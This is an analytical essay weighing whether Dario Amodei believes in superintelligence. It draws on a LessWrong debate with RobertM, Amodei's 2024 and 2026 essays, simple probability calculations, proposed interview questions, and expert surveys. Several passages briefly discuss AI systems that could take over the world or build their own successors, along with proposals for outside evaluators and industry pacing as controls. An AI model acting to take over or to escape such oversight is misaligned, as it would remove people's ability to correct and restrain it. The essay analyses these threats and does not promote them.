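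RobertM's other main evidence is that several Anthropic employees confirmed, in his paraphrase, that Amodei was less convinced about superintelligence than they were. Another commenter had the same impression from conversations with staff. Employees know Amodei much better than outsiders do, so their reports deserve some weight. But an employee who expects to live to see Dyson spheres could consider Amodei unconvinced even if Amodei accepts both parts of the claim. RobertM adds that no employee has told him that Amodei does expect such things. Their silence is weak evidence, because staff have many reasons not to correct a forum post about their chief executive.

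RobertM also cited the political damage that Amodei has accepted in arguing for chip export controls as a sign that Amodei worries about misuse. RobertM reasoned that if Amodei gives catastrophe a 25% chance, any part of that 25% that comes from misuse can't also come from AI systems with bad goals. A commenter replied that in most groups, people who worry more about misuse also worry more about bad goals. RobertM conceded that his inference didn't necessarily hold, since both could happen in the same world. Both fears make sense without the two-part claim.

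How much all this adds up to depends on whether the pieces are independent. Suppose that someone starts undecided, and that the four texts from 2013 to 2024 are each twice as likely to come from a person who doubts the claim as from one who accepts it. If they are independent, the chance that Amodei doubts it rises to

2⁴ / (2⁴ + 1) ≈ 94%

But all four might reflect a single habit, such as a dislike of speculative talk. They would then count as roughly one piece of evidence, and the figure would be only about 67%.

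### Rival explanations

One commenter suggested that Amodei believes in superintelligence but avoids admitting it because doing so could lose him political support. In his 2024 essay, Amodei complained that writing about radical AI futures often reads like "a fantasy for a narrow subculture" and puts most people off. He added that he was objecting to the tone and its hidden assumptions, not to the claim that the technologies were possible.

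RobertM thinks Amodei is capable of speaking strategically but that the essay is roughly his real view, since it follows from what he said in 2017. The 2013 meeting supports this reading, because Amodei had no company to protect then and was talking to people who would have welcomed a strong belief in superintelligence. It would also be odd for someone hiding such a belief to write, as Amodei did in January 2026, that AI systems could take over the world.

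Another commenter thought Amodei treats superintelligence as outside his responsibility. On this account, he doesn't deny that people could build it, perhaps soon after the country of geniuses, but he doesn't plan to build it himself. He therefore regards detailed theorizing about it as a distraction from the systems he is building, and leaves it for future people and AI systems to deal with.

A related suggestion is that Anthropic's staff avoid confident public claims about speculative matters, whereas LessWrong's users prefer to work out where an idea leads and hold their conclusions tentatively. One participant recalled an Anthropic employee who agreed that building something massively superhuman would obviously be extremely dangerous and concluded that people should not do it.

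This explains the 2016 paper and the 2017 panel well, but not the interview with Douthat, in which Amodei set the "Machine God" aside and also doubted how much more effective it would be than the geniuses. Whether he doubts superintelligence or only declines to plan for it may matter little to someone predicting Anthropic's decisions, but it matters to someone trying to change his mind. He would need evidence about what greater intelligence could do if he doubts it, or a reason to plan for it now if he already accepts the possibility.

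The last explanation is that Amodei accepts the possibility but wants society to use such power slowly. RobertM replies that nobody could coherently hold both positions. As a claim about preferences, this is wrong, as the example of nuclear weapons showed.

The reply is much stronger as a claim about expectations. Suppose that five companies could build the more powerful system, and that each has a 5% chance of going ahead in any given year. The chance that all five hold back for ten years is

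0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

Someone who believes in superintelligence and also *expects* slow change has to explain what will restrain the companies. If he can't, his forecast fits better with the view that a more powerful system would add little. RobertM's objection thus applies to a believer who relies on restraint without a way to secure it.

### Where Amodei and RobertM disagree

One commenter helped locate the disagreement by dividing the dispute into achievable intelligence, the world's resistance to change and voluntary restraint. Amodei and RobertM seem fairly close on the first. RobertM argues that minds much smarter than ours should be possible, because human brains run on extremely constrained hardware and already vary a great deal in ability. Amodei concedes that AI may exceed the genius level. They may still differ on how far beyond it AI could go, and RobertM allows that the whole dispute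 might depend on what each means by "vastly smarter".

Amodei and RobertM differ most clearly on how much the world would slow a superintelligence down. Even if a machine far beyond any genius were already running, Amodei's reasons for expecting medicine to take years, such as slow experiments, would still apply. RobertM would expect the machine to find a way around many of these obstacles.

Each man's view of restraint depends partly on his view of resistance. Amodei can be relaxed about a company that secretly builds something beyond the country of geniuses if he thinks it would gain only a small advantage. If he came to agree with RobertM about resistance, he would see the same company as an emergency.

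### The two essays of 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei writes that if the trend continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He also thinks AI systems may be only one or two years from building their successors on their own. This is strong evidence that he expects machines to pass the human level and accepts the practicality claim, at least for intelligence somewhat above that level.

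Whether he supports the returns claim depends on the baseline. He thinks his imagined country of 50 million could take over the world, so he expects intelligence above that of any existing institution to bring enormous power. But that power comes from many minds working at great speed, so we can't infer from it what he thinks one far greater mind would add.

The essay is also evidence that he confines himself to systems he can plan for. He begins by specifying that the level of AI that concerns him is the powerful AI of his 2024 essay. He distrusts predictions about AI made from first principles and wants stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger before governments take much more drastic action.

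Readers who share many of RobertM's fears took the essay in the opposite way. Shapira took it for granted that Amodei believes in superintelligence, describing him as someone who expects a "superintelligence singularity" within a couple of years, and complained that the essay lacked the alarm such a forecast calls for. Stewart agreed, though he welcomed its broad message that AI could end very badly. RobertM, by contrast, had thought the accomplishments Amodei forecast in 2024 were too modest for a believer in superintelligence.

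In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* describes the steps he proposed. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

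These proposals partly supply the plan for stopping that RobertM found missing in 2017. Much of that plan is still only a proposal, because coordination and global cooperation would need other companies and governments to agree. But the proposals weaken RobertM's charge of incoherence, because a person who proposes ways to restrain everybody can consistently hope for slow change.

The essay is weaker evidence of whether Amodei believes the returns claim. In a comment on embedded evaluators, RobertM wrote that the argument for them depends on believing that AI could go very badly wrong, in ways that most human projects can't. He acknowledged that someone might favour them just because AI is highly consequential, but he would expect that person to propose a very different system of oversight. By his reasoning, Amodei's proposal suggests that Amodei takes catastrophe seriously. But a country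 of geniuses that could take over the world would be reason enough to slow down, whether or not more intelligent AI would be much more powerful.

### Questions that would reveal the belief

We learn little by asking people whether they believe in superintelligence, because they may understand the question in several ways. More specific questions can separate the parts of the belief. The questions in the table use the country of geniuses as a baseline wherever possible, since almost everyone agrees that it would be more powerful than one person.

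| Question | Answer from someone who expects large returns far above the human level | Answer from someone who doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| With the same equipment and deadline, what could the best system people can build do that a country of geniuses could not? | Names particular feats and how long they might take | Much the same things, slightly sooner |
| If nobody held AI research back for a century, how far would it get? | Far enough to perform those feats | Either not that far, or far enough but with little extra power |
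| What test result would make you refuse to train the next model, and who else would have to refuse? | Gives a threshold and a way to restrain competitors, or admits to needing both | May see little reason for a threshold beyond the country of geniuses |
| What should people see in the next five years if you are right? | Gains from smarter systems that extra copies of weaker ones can't match | Gains from extra copies, with smarter systems adding little |

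Probabilities would make the answers easier to compare. One person might give an 80% chance that people can build such a system and a 30% chance that, if built, it would bring large extra power. Another might give 30% and 80%. Both put the chance of the two together at 24%, but they disagree about both claims, and different evidence would change their minds.

A person who wants to hide the belief can still give misleading answers. Costly private decisions are harder to fake, such as how much of its safety research a company devotes to systems far beyond the best human experts. But a company that holds the belief might still spend little on such research because it doesn't know how to do it.

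Surveys of AI researchers have come close to asking about the two parts separately. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts to suppose that machines could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 75%. This is close to the practicality claim. Müller and Bostrom also asked how good or bad the effect on humanity would be, but that doesn't measure how much power respondents expected the extra intelligence to bring.

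Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be *vastly* better than people at all tasks within two years of machines doing every task better and more cheaply, and a 20% chance that technology worldwide would improve explosively in that time. Some respondents evidently thought technology might advance explosively without vastly superhuman machines, as it would if cheap copies of human-level machines were enough. To measure belief in the returns claim, a survey could ask the same people how likely explosive improvement is if vastly better machines exist, and how likely it is if machines stay near the human level. The difference between their answers would show how much they expect from the extra intelligence.
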